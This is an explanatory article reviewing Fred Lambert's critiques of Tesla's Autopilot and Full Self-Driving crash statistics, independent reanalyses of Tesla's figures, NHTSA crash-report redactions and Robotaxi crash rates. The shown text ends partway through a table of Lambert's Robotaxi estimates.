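# Fred Lambert's critique of Tesla's Autopilot safety statistics and crash data

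## Tesla's safety reports and Lambert's first response, 2018 to 2024

Fred Lambert is editor in chief and main writer of Electrek, a news site that covers Tesla, electric vehicles and green energy. Lambert argues that Tesla's safety statistics make its driver-assistance software look safer than the data support, and that Tesla conceals what its cars did in crashes it has to report to the government. In 2019, by contrast, Lambert held Tesla up as an example to other carmakers.

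### The software and the crash data

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems. Autopilot, the basic one, steers, accelerates and brakes, mostly on highways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. Despite FSD's name, both are Level 2 systems on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of 0 to 5, meaning that they control steering and speed while a human driver must watch the road throughout. A system at Level 3 or above, which does the driving itself, is called an automated driving system (ADS). In *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any moment. Autopilot came with every new Tesla for nearly seven years, until the company dropped it from new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America in January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic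 safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026).

Tesla's Vehicle Safety Report, a quarterly publication that began in 2018, uses one measure, miles between crashes. Tesla divides the miles its cars drove in some condition, such as with Autopilot on, by the number of crashes in that condition, so a higher figure is better. A figure of 3.34 million miles equals 29.9 crashes per 100 million miles.

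The measure adjusts for the amount of driving but not the type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars crash once per 4 million miles on highways and once per million miles in town, with or without the software. If drivers used the software only on highways, it would average 4 million miles per crash, while manual driving split evenly between highway and town would average 1.6 million. The software would appear two and a half times as safe even though it had no effect on the crash rate.

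The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects different crash data. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order (SGO) that requires named companies to report certain crashes. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers Level 2 crashes on public roads if the system was on, or someone tried and failed to switch it on, at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company must report such a crash within five days if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user. The reporting threshold is lower for an ADS and includes tow-aways and some crashes with only property damage.

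NHTSA posts the reports online every month, leaving out personal details and any fields that companies claim as confidential business information. Withholding on confidentiality grounds later became one of Lambert's main subjects. NHTSA does not ask for mileage. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that the counts are not adjusted for miles driven, and that a company whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes because it learns of more. NHTSA declined to add mileage in 2026. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the order is an early-warning mechanism and not currently a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparison. Because Tesla publishes rates without the underlying crash counts and mileage, and NHTSA publishes crashes without mileage, an outsider who wants a national crash rate for Autopilot has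 to start from Tesla's published rates.

### The first reports, 2018 to 2020

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised quarterly safety figures in May 2018 while complaining about press coverage of Tesla crashes. The first report, published that October, gave one accident or "crash-like event" for every 3.34 million miles driven with Autopilot on and one for every 1.92 million miles without it. It compared these with NHTSA's national figure of one crash every 492,000 miles. Tesla's count, unlike NHTSA's, included near misses, which in this respect made the comparison less favorable to Tesla. Lambert's colleague Jameson Dow covered the report for Electrek in *Tesla publishes first quarterly Vehicle Safety Report*. He welcomed the figures but wanted Tesla to release more than two.

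Others objected to the comparison that same week. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla touts Autopilot's safety record, though experts allege data shenanigans* noted that Tesla recommended Autopilot mainly for limited-access highways, while the national figure covered all roads and conditions. Tesla owners also had higher incomes than average and much newer cars, and the fleet was small, at well under half a million vehicles compared with 271 million on US roads. The newspaper quoted Nidhi Kalra, who had studied the subject at the research institute RAND, as saying that an answer on injuries and deaths might take hundreds of millions or billions of miles of driving.

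Tesla's third safety report, covering the first quarter of 2019, showed 2.87 million miles between crashes with Autopilot, down from 2.91 million in the second report and 3.34 million in the first. Without Autopilot, the distance rose from 1.58 million miles to 1.76 million over the latest quarter. The national figure was 436,000. In Electrek (2019), Lambert called it "great" that Tesla kept its promise to publish "even when the data is not improving". No other carmaker was doing so, and Lambert suggested that perhaps they should. The drop was hard to attribute to winter weather, because crashes without Autopilot had become rarer over the same months. It also conflicted with Lambert's own impression that Autopilot had improved.

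Lambert's praise for the disclosure was reasonable because Tesla had no duty to publish anything. But he also concluded from the figures that a driver was less likely to crash with Autopilot on than off, and the 2018 objection about road type applies fully to that conclusion.

Electrek took up the objection within the year. In its *Tesla updates Autopilot safety numbers; almost 9x safer than average driving* (2019), Dow mentioned both the highway problem and the age of the cars, but gave them little weight, judging by the headline. Lambert raised both problems in January 2020, in Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot crash rate increases, but still lower than without Autopilot*. Because drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways, Lambert wrote, it was "not really useful to compare those two datasets", and the national figure included older cars that crash more. Lambert preferred to compare Autopilot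 with Teslas driven without Autopilot or active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and found the result promising. That comparison deals with the age of the cars but still doesn't account for the difference in roads.

Lambert had expressed statistical doubts within nine months of the praise. He described the data in that article as imperfect but the best available, and Electrek's coverage hardly departed from that view for the next three years.

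| Quarter | Autopilot on (million miles between crashes) | Autopilot off (million miles) | US average (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2018 | 3.34 | 1.92 | 492,000 |
| Q1 2019 | 2.87 | 1.76 | 436,000 |
| Q4 2019 | 3.07 | 2.10 with active safety features, 1.64 without | 479,000 |
| Q4 2021 | 4.31 | 1.59 | 484,000 |
| Q3 2022 | 6.26 | 1.71 | 652,000 |
| Q1 2024 | 7.63 | 0.955 | 670,000 |
| Q2 2024 | 6.88 | 1.45 | 670,000 |

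These are the figures as Tesla first published them. The rows are less alike than they look.

### New categories, gaps and revised figures

Until early 2021, Tesla sorted its miles into three groups: Autopilot on, Autopilot off with active safety features, and Autopilot off without them. The report for the second quarter of 2021 used only two: "Autopilot technology (Autosteer and active safety features)" and "not using Autopilot technology (no Autosteer and active safety features)". Autosteer is the lane-keeping part of Autopilot. Tesla no longer listed a separate group for people driving without Autopilot but with active safety features such as emergency braking. InsideEVs noted the change in *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* and was unsure whether the new figures could be compared with the old ones. Electrek noted it in January 2022 but continued to compare quarters.

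InsideEVs also reproduced the rule Tesla used at the time to count crashes. Tesla counted a crash if an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which it said happens in nearly every crash above about 12 miles per hour. It attributed the crash to Autopilot if the system had been on within five seconds of impact. This rule does not include the near misses of 2018. Its five-second window is also much shorter than the 30 seconds in NHTSA's order, but the order has a different purpose, which is to collect reports of any crash in which the system might have played a part.

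After its report for the fourth quarter of 2021, Tesla published no safety reports for about a year. In January 2023 it released three quarters at once, and Kane (2023) noted in *Tesla Safety Report Returns* that the company had also reviewed and updated its past data. The report for the fourth quarter of 2022 came out a few months later. Tesla then stopped publishing again, and this gap lasted into 2024.

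The most careful look at the revised figures is by Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who studies vehicle automation and has been a paid expert witness for plaintiffs suing Tesla. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares archived copies of Tesla's web page and dates the revision to between 5 and 8 January 2023. A first version went online in November 2023, and the final one, with data to the end of 2023, in August 2024. Lambert, in Electrek's *Tesla's Autopilot safety data is getting worse*, later placed the editing of old data at the 2024 return, a year too late by this evidence. Tesla explained in footnotes that it had found events in which no airbag or restraint deployed, events it had counted twice, and invalid or duplicate mileage records.

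The changes to the Autopilot figures were modest. They lowered the crash rate by an average of 3.6% across 14 quarters, with individual quarters ranging from a 10.8% decrease to a 12.7% increase. The largest increase was in the third quarter of 2019, the subject of Electrek's "almost 9x" headline, when the distance between crashes changed from 4.34 million miles to about 3.85 million.

After Tesla merged its two groups without Autopilot into one, the merged crash rate followed the old rate for driving *without* active safety features almost exactly. This is odd because nearly all manual driving in a Tesla has some such feature running, so the merged rate should be close to the old rate *with* them. Automatic emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive and works from about 3 to 124 miles per hour. Goodall cites a survey of cars at service departments that found 93%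 of front crash prevention systems switched on.

Goodall calculates what the revised rate implies about the distance driven with and without active safety features. If the revised rate *r* is a weighted average of the old rate with active safety features, *a*, and the old rate without them, *b*, then the weight on *a* is (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). In the first quarter of 2020, *a* was 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles, *b* was 64.1 and *r* was 61.3, which gives a weight of 0.14. Teslas would have had to travel roughly six times as far with no active safety feature running as with one. This was the most balanced of the eleven quarters Goodall examined. In eight of them, the revised rate was higher than both old rates, which is impossible for a weighted average. Goodall attributes this to Tesla's reclassifying of crashes.

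Goodall considers three explanations. The first is that Tesla counted a mile as "with active safety features" only if every feature was running. This fails because one feature works only below 10 miles per hour and another only between 40 and 90, so no mile would qualify. The second is that Tesla used some other sorting rule, such as a minimum number of active features, or that older cars and software fell outside its definition. The public data can't settle this. The third is that some of the data went missing from the merged category. The 2021 label can be read as "no Autosteer and no active safety features", which would leave out ordinary manual driving with emergency braking on.

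Goodall leans towards missing data as the explanation, partly because the old rate with active safety features fluctuated less from quarter to quarter than the rate without them, as one would expect of the larger sample. The note is right not to draw a conclusion, because the fleet and its software were also changing, which makes any argument from fluctuation less certain. The note also doesn't show that any omission was intentional.

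Whatever the cause, the revisions make Autopilot's apparent advantage much larger. In the report that Lambert praised in 2019, as first published, Teslas went 1.6 times as far between crashes with Autopilot as without. In the revised figures for the same quarter, the ratio is 2.3, almost entirely because the figure for human drivers is worse.

### From praise to suspicion, 2023 and 2024

When Tesla resumed the reports in January 2023, Electrek called them "a very limited dataset" but hoped that their return was a step towards figures on FSD. Lambert was less forgiving after Tesla stopped publishing again. Late in 2023 he published *Tesla hasn't released Autopilot safety data in a year* on Electrek, and also asked in the headline whether the company had something to hide. Tesla had no US press office to ask, so Lambert guessed that either Tesla no longer found the report useful, or Autopilot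 had stopped improving and Tesla did not want to show it. He thought the second was "a real possibility", given how little Tesla disclosed elsewhere. Companies such as Waymo and Cruise filed data on their self-driving tests with California, but Tesla did not have to, because it maintained that FSD was a Level 2 system and not a self-driving test.

In May 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.63 million miles driven with Autopilot in the first quarter of the year. In Electrek's *Tesla finally releases Autopilot safety data after more than a year*, Lambert pointed out that the first quarter of 2023, one of the quarters for which Tesla had withheld data, was markedly worse than the same quarter of 2022. He concluded that Tesla had stopped publishing the data when they looked bad and resumed when they looked good, and that this showed "a lack of transparency".

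The inference is plausible, but a table in Goodall's note complicates it. The table gives crash rates for manual driving in every quarter of 2023 and cites Tesla's page as of 24 February 2024. If that date is right, Tesla had published at least some of the missing figures about three months before Lambert's article, and before the end of the good quarter that supposedly prompted their release. The table also shows the rate for manual driving rising in early 2023, from 82.6 crashes per 100 million miles to 90.9, so the bad quarter was not limited to Autopilot. Neither point explains why Tesla went so long without publishing the figures.

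Lambert set out his settled view in an article on the next report, Electrek's *Tesla releases new safety report, claims improvement in Autopilot crashes*. He argued that the data do not account for the difference between highways and city streets, and are "only really worth comparing" with themselves over time, ideally against the same quarter a year earlier, since crashes rise in winter. This narrower comparison is sensible, and it avoids the mismatch with the average American driver, the subject of a much louder dispute in 2025 and 2026. It works only if Autopilot means the same thing from one year to the next. Lambert conceded in the same article that this had become "murky" because the figures left out FSD even though Autopilot now ran on a limited version of the same software.

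## The dispute over "10 times safer", 2025 and 2026

On an earnings call in July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that FSD was "10x safer" and that this would help sell cars. The figure came from Tesla's quarterly safety reports. For the second quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.69 million miles driven with Autopilot on, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Lambert called the comparison "highly misleading" in Electrek's *Tesla’s own data confirms Autopilot safety regressed in 2025* (2025).

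### Lambert's objections

Lambert objected that the data came from Tesla alone. The company counted only crashes that set off an airbag or other restraint, and at the time it disclosed neither the number of crashes nor the miles driven. The national figure included minor crashes that Tesla left out, which skewed the comparison. The missing totals also limited Lambert's own use of the reports, because readers couldn't judge whether a change between quarters was more than chance.

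Lambert also repeated the point that Tesla owners are richer than average and drive newer cars, both of which are associated with fewer crashes. Reuters later put the average age at 4.1 years for Teslas and 12.8 years for all US vehicles.

Lambert's most basic objection was that Autopilot needs a supervising driver, so the reports compare "Autopilot plus humans against humans". He added in Electrek that October that nobody can know how many crashes those drivers prevented. The reports therefore can't show that the software drives better than a person, since a system that often needed a driver to intervene could still have an excellent crash record. People may still crash less with Autopilot on than off, which is what an owner deciding whether to use it needs to know. Testing that requires comparing driving on similar roads, and road type was Lambert's remaining objection.

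### Correcting for road type

Baselines that Tesla published in November 2025 allow a rough estimate of how much Autopilot's figures gain from its use mostly on highways. Tesla put the US average at 1.5 million miles per major collision on highways and 505,000 elsewhere. It gave no highway share for Autopilot, so assume 90%. An average driver with that mix would have

0.90 / 1.5 + 0.10 / 0.505 ≈ 0.80 crashes per million miles,

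or one crash every 1.25 million miles. Autopilot's figure for the third quarter of 2025 was 6.36 million, which Tesla advertised as nine times better than average. Against the matching baseline it is about five times better. The assumed share makes only a modest difference: 80% gives a ratio of 5.9, and 100% gives 4.2. The baselines themselves are less solid. Federal data have no comparable split by road type, so Tesla estimated one from crashes in its own manually driven cars.

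In the peer-reviewed study *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) made a more careful adjustment. He used Tesla's reports from the third quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2021, when the company still gave a separate rate for manual driving with active safety features. Autopilot's crash rate was on average 43% lower than that rate.

Goodall needed to know where people drove and how crash risk varied by type of road. For where people drove, he used data from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had recorded 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more accounted for 93% of Autopilot miles but 30% of manual miles. For crash risk, he used a US study that had recorded 3,500 drivers between 2012 and 2014. Those drivers had 2.01 times as many severe or police-reportable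 crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

He then calculated what each crash rate would have been with 28% of miles on freeways, the share in the US study. In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If *f* is the rate on freeways, then 0.93*f* + 0.07 × 2.01*f* = 23.9, so *f* is 22.3. With 28% of miles on freeways, the rate becomes 0.28*f* + 0.72 × 2.01*f*, or about 38.6. The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already had nearly that mix. Autopilot's advantage falls from 51% to 22% for that quarter, and from an average of 43% to 10% over all eleven quarters. In two of the quarters, Autopilot has a higher crash rate than manual driving after the adjustment.

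Adjusting for the age of Tesla owners, who are mostly between 50 and 70, raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. This affects Autopilot and manual driving alike, so it weakens the comparison with the general public but leaves the 10% difference between the two driving modes roughly unchanged.

The MIT data Goodall used date from early 2018 and come largely from around Boston, and a 55 mph speed limit is only a rough sign of a freeway. Because Tesla's definition of a crash is unclear, he also couldn't compare its cars directly with the national rate. His result describes Autopilot up to early 2021, not the version Lambert was writing about.

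### Did Autopilot get worse in 2025?

The only comparison Lambert still thought useful was of Autopilot with itself a year earlier, and he found that it had "clearly regressed". Miles between crashes fell from 7.63 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 7.44 million a year later, and from 6.88 million to 6.69 million in the second quarter. The third-quarter figure fell from 7.08 million, reported by Kothari (2024) in *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, to 6.36 million in 2025. Nedelea (2025), in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*, agreed with Lambert that the third-quarter fall was a regression. Lambert also argued that the data were more believable now that they made Tesla look bad. That is a fair reason to trust the figures, but it doesn't help determine whether the decline was real or due to chance.

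If crashes are independent, the relative difference between two counts of about *N* crashes has a standard error of roughly √(2/*N*). For a 2.8% change to be statistically significant at the 95% level, 1.96 × √(2/*N*) must be no more than 0.028, so *N* must be at least 9,800 in each quarter. At 6.69 million miles per crash, that means about 66 billion miles on Autopilot in three months. Teslas with active safety features covered about 7.6 billion miles under manual control in North America in that quarter, so cars on Autopilot can't have driven nearly that far. The falls in the first two quarters are therefore indistinguishable from chance. The 10% fall in the third would be significant with only about 700 crashes per quarter, or 4.5 to 5 billion Autopilot miles. Tesla has not published the mileage needed to check whether Autopilot reached that number.

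The same table in Lambert's article shows that miles between crashes without Autopilot rose by 58% in the first quarter and fell by 34% in the second. Changes that large are implausible in ordinary driving by millions of cars, which is another reason for caution. A likely explanation is in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of FSD data that the company prepared to support its application for European approval. It lists airbag-level crashes and miles by quarter for manually driven Teslas, with and without active safety features. The last two rows below are totals across its four classes of road.

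| Miles between crashes, change from same quarter of 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on (quarterly reports) | −2.5% | −2.8% | −10% |
| Autopilot off (quarterly reports) | +58% | −34% | −23% |
| Manual, with active safety features (dashboard) | +10% | +2% | +1% |
| Manual, no active safety features (dashboard) | +49% | −50% | −14% |

The crash rate for ordinary manual driving hardly changed. The swings in the quarterly reports resemble those of cars with no active safety features, mainly early Model S and Model X cars. That group drove only about 50 million miles a quarter and had between 38 and 69 crashes, so chance could change its rate a great deal. For the second quarter of 2024, the two sources agree almost exactly, at 1.45 million miles per crash. In the other five quarters, the published figure is 20% to 41% higher than the dashboard's. This partial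 match suggests that Tesla's category for driving without Autopilot left out most normal driving, which is one possible reading of its ambiguous label. If so, Lambert's table labeled the row "active-safety only" when it measured the opposite.

This makes a large difference to Autopilot's apparent advantage. By the published figures for the second quarter of 2025, cars using Autopilot went almost seven times as far between crashes as cars driven without it. The ratio is 3.2 if the comparison is instead with the dashboard's figure for manual driving with active safety features, 2.06 million miles between crashes. Neither ratio is adjusted for the types of road driven on.

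If each quarter had an even chance of going up or down, three falls in a row would happen one time in eight, so they are weak evidence of a downward trend in the figure and weaker evidence that the software got worse. Reuters says the quarterly reports cover both FSD and Autopilot, although Lambert and Kothari had said they left FSD out. If Reuters is right, the growth of FSD in towns could have lowered the average without any given road becoming less safe. The comparison also depends on the base year, since the third-quarter figure for 2025 was worse than for 2024 but better than the 5.8 million miles that Kothari gives for 2023.

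### A new method in November 2025

Tesla replaced this comparison in November 2025. The new report covered only FSD and separated highways from other roads, and major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, from minor ones. O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, called it the most detailed look yet at the software's safety. Drivers using FSD in North America went about 5 million miles between major collisions, and Tesla claimed this was seven times fewer collisions than the US average. Tesla also compared FSD with its own cars driven manually.

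The changes answered part of Lambert's objection about roads, but the national comparison still had a serious flaw. For its own cars, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed. For the US average, it used a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away, and many such crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. The older "10 times" claim had the same mismatch. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid that comparison for Reuters in May 2026, using airbag crashes on both sides. The advantage fell from about ten times to about three, and two other researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it. Benedetti did not consider three the true figure either, because the comparison still did not account for differences in vehicle age, road type and driver supervision.

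Combining Benedetti's correction with the road-mix example would reduce Autopilot's advantage from fivefold to somewhat less than twofold. This is a rough estimate because the gap between tow-away and airbag crashes may differ from road to road.

Tesla says it chose the tow-away sample because its severity most closely matched that of major collisions. This explains why it passed over a broader database of police-reported crashes, but not why it ignored the airbag crashes within the sample it chose. Lambert responded to the investigation in an Electrek article, *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, writing that this was "not a choice you make by accident". The error is well established and favors Tesla, but Lambert inferred the motive. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

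Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had pointed out the tow-away problem within days of the report. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argued that the proper test compares similar cars with FSD on and off. On highways, Tesla's figures were 8.9 million miles with FSD and 5 million for manual driving with active safety features, a ratio of 1.8. Even that ratio could favor FSD, because drivers may turn it on for easier miles and people who pay for it may be safer drivers. Koopman also knew of several fatal crashes after which Tesla said it had received no data because the car was too badly damaged to transmit any.

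Koopman also looked at Teslas built before 2014, which Tesla had offered as a stand-in for the average American car. Off highways, these went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 for the US average. Old Teslas without the software therefore appeared about one and a half times as safe as average, whether because of their drivers, their roads or the way Tesla counts collisions. Koopman's attempt to test Tesla's road split against federal statistics is less convincing, because it compares crashes on and off highways with deaths on rural and urban roads.

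Koopman and Reuters also criticized Tesla's five-second rule for attributing crashes, which the company kept for FSD. Koopman argued that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. Under the rule, a crash eight seconds after a driver takes over counts as manual driving, which lowers FSD's crash rate and slightly raises the rate it is compared with. NHTSA's 30-second window would include such crashes, but also ones unrelated to the software, such as a crash on an exit ramp after a routine switch to manual control. Nobody outside Tesla can say how many crashes fall between the two limits.

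### FSD against manually driven Teslas

Tesla's best reply is to compare cars within its own fleet rather than with the national average. Tesla calls this comparison the "most direct and statistically valid" one, since the same sensors and the same definition apply to both groups. The dashboard for European regulators gives the North American counts for January to October 2025, in which "manual" means cars with active safety features.

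| Road | FSD: major collisions / million miles driven | Manual: major collisions / million miles driven | FSD rate compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 / 1,206 | 2,430 / 11,409 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 29 / 201 | 1,153 / 2,511 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 162 / 423 | 6,275 / 8,258 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 49 / 82 | 2,810 / 2,812 | 40% lower |

All four differences are statistically significant. If the manual drivers had covered FSD's miles on each class of road at their usual rates, they would have had about 750 major collisions. The cars using FSD had 382. This comparison avoids the mismatch between airbag and tow-truck crash counts, most of the road-type problem and the comparison with other makes of car. It also includes the totals that Lambert said were missing, at least for FSD. It shows a difference of a factor of about two, far below the factor of seven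 that Tesla advertised.

At the manual rates above, a driver who did 90% of their miles on highways would go about 3.7 million miles between major collisions. Autopilot's figure of 6.36 million miles is roughly 1.7 times that, if 90% is the right highway share for Autopilot.

The uncontrolled differences could still be large. Tesla acknowledges that the dashboard doesn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and calls its results "observational associations". The FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer and cameras, while the manual group's 25 billion miles must include many older cars. Owners also choose when to switch FSD on, and may take over when a situation looks bad. Koopman concluded from the November report that "we can conclude nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety. That is too strong for the later data, because a halving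 on similar roads is worth explaining. But the data can't show how much of the halving comes from the software rather than from the cars, the drivers and when they choose to use FSD.

The dashboard is better evidence of improvement over time. On urban collectors, the busier streets within towns, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. The highway rate rose by 17%, which could easily be due to chance. Lambert also wrote, in his article on the Reuters investigation, that FSD was "undoubtedly getting better", at least on Hardware 4, but warned that drivers who see fewer mistakes may stop watching for the next one. Tesla counters that only 0.6% of FSD lane changes came shortly after its monitoring system had asked the driver to look at the road. That figure depends on how strict the monitoring is.

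### Tesla's later claims and the regulators

Tesla continued to emphasize its comparison with the national average. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million miles. When Lambert covered the new figures in Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), Tesla was comparing that distance with a US average of 660,000 miles, a ratio of eight. He objected that the comparison is misleading because Tesla and NHTSA count crashes differently.

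*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports that the claim had reached nine times fewer major collisions by November 2026. It also calculates that non-highway driving grew from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. With the newer mix, an average driver would go about 820,000 miles between major collisions on Tesla's 2025 baselines, versus roughly 700,000 for all driving. Road type, which accounted for nearly half of Autopilot's "9x", therefore inflates FSD's ratio only slightly, and the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes is now the larger problem.

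Tesla also showed Swedish and Dutch officials a slide with the seven-times comparison, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*. In September 2026, Tesla claimed, based on European driving, that FSD was 4.1 times less likely to be in a collision than manually driven Teslas. The data covered 102 million kilometers in five countries, according to Benzinga's *Tesla Touts Full Self-Driving as 4.1X Less Likely to Crash* (2026). At FSD's North American rate, that distance would produce only about 13 major collisions, so any estimate for serious crashes would be imprecise.

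In the United States, NHTSA referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment on the statistics. On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison. Their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) relies on Reuters and Koopman for its criticisms of the statistics and adds no new analysis. Three weeks after NHTSA had declined to collect mileage, the senators wanted companies to disclose miles traveled, road types, crash severity and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether the agency had ever checked Tesla's claims or requested the underlying data, and why it let Tesla redact details from its crash reports. They set a deadline of 6 July, but no reply from NHTSA appears to be public as of early December 2026.

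## Redacted crash reports and the Robotaxi crash rate, June 2025 to May 2026

Lambert had been complaining about Tesla's redaction of crash details for at least a year by the time the senators asked NHTSA why it allowed this. The public version of an SGO report shows the month of the crash, the car's speed, what it collided with and how badly anyone was hurt. Usually only the narrative, a few sentences written by the company, explains who hit whom. In Tesla's reports that field read "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION".

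A company that wants to keep information from the public must apply to NHTSA's Office of the Chief Counsel, which decides the claim. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, sets out the procedure. The company submits a full version with the confidential passages in brackets, a public version without them, a certificate and a letter of justification. Tesla claimed confidentiality for three kinds of information in its SGO reports: the hardware and software versions, the narrative, and whether the car was within the conditions the system is designed for (its operational design domain).

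The legal test comes from a 2019 Supreme Court decision that Tesla cites in its requests. Under that test, commercial information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Neither condition depends on how useful the information would be for road safety.

### The Washington Post's lawsuit

The Washington Post sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act in May 2024, according to Law360's record of the case. The newspaper wanted the details NHTSA had withheld about crashes involving Autopilot and FSD. Tesla joined the agency in opposing disclosure.

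Lambert covered Tesla's main argument in the June 2025 Electrek article *Tesla admits it would ‘suffer financial harm’*. Tesla told the court that if NHTSA released the hardware and software versions, competitors could count the crashes for each one and judge the company's "rate of progress". Eddie Gates, a Tesla director in charge of field reliability, added that rivals could learn how Tesla investigates crashes and use its systems' weaknesses to improve their own. Tesla also worried about unfair conclusions, arguing that the reports may reflect only preliminary investigations, which competitors could use to promote their products at Tesla's expense (Hurd, 2025, *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*).

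The newspaper replied that the versions can't be secret, because drivers can see them in their own cars. Tesla answered that owners expect such information to stay private when they share it with the company, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*.

The newspaper's reply doesn't fully answer Tesla's argument, because an owner knows the version in one car, while Tesla was worried about a list of versions for thousands of crashes. But rivals would learn less from that list than Tesla suggested. Without the miles driven on each version, nobody could tell whether a version with many crashes was dangerous or just widely installed.

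Lambert thought disclosure would mainly make the public better informed. Even if competitors did learn from Tesla's crashes, he wrote, driver-assistance systems would become safer, and he asked, "Isn't that the goal?" This is a good argument for changing the rules, but it doesn't settle whether Tesla's information was legally confidential. Lambert's headline was also a little unfair in calling Tesla's claim of financial harm an admission, since Tesla was using that harm as its reason for keeping the data private.

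The judge mostly agreed with Tesla and NHTSA. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records*, a legal news report Mealey's published in April 2026, says the court found the version data and the narratives confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. The court could not conclude that NHTSA had shown that releasing the operational design domain data would cause such harm. Lambert had written in 2025 that Tesla "abuses" NHTSA's confidentiality policies. The ruling makes that hard to defend as a legal claim, though he can still argue that Tesla should have chosen to publish the information.

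### NHTSA's audit of late reports

Some of Tesla's crash reports also reached NHTSA very late. On 19 August 2025 the agency opened an audit, and its notice, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), lists 123 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. Under the order in force at the time, most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla submitted many of them in a single batch and blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

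In September, NHTSA asked Tesla for any reportable crashes that customers had described in complaints or warranty claims but that Tesla had not reported. In a revised letter on 10 October, it asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had covered, and whether Tesla had finished searching the older data that its systems had failed to flag. The agency also asked about communication faults in the cars that might have kept Tesla from learning of crashes promptly.

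Tesla gave its initial response on 21 November 2025 and asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts confidential "in perpetuity". Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) argues that releasing those parts would show competitors how the company's cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published findings or closed the audit.

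A separate NHTSA investigation, into how FSD handles glare and other poor visibility, supports the concern about missing crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reported that Tesla had said limits in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency believed this could have led to under-reporting over part of the period. The same notice mentions a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla reported on 27 June 2024. The gap alone doesn't prove the report was late, because the deadline runs from when Tesla learned of the crash. In September 2025, Lambert had described the audit as an investigation of Tesla for "misreporting". Tesla did file reports late, but NHTSA has not said that it deliberately held them back.

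### Lambert's Robotaxi crash rates

Tesla launched its Robotaxi ride service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen cars. Each carried a safety monitor who could stop the car. Tesla reports Robotaxi crashes under the ADS heading, separately from Autopilot and FSD crashes.

In September 2025, Electrek's *Tesla is trying to hide 3 Robotaxi accidents* covered the first three Robotaxi crashes, all from July. One involved a minor injury. Tesla had redacted the narrative in every crash report, while competitors such as Waymo, which runs driverless robotaxis, published theirs. Lambert wrote that the redactions made it hard to assess how responsible the automated system was. He soon began calculating crash rates anyway, once Tesla released some mileage figures.

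| Lambert's estimate | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash | Rate relative to one crash per 500,000 miles | Rate relative to one crash per 200,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 | 8.0 times | 3.2 times |
| January 2026 | 9 | 500,000 | 55,600 | 9.0 times | 3.6 times |
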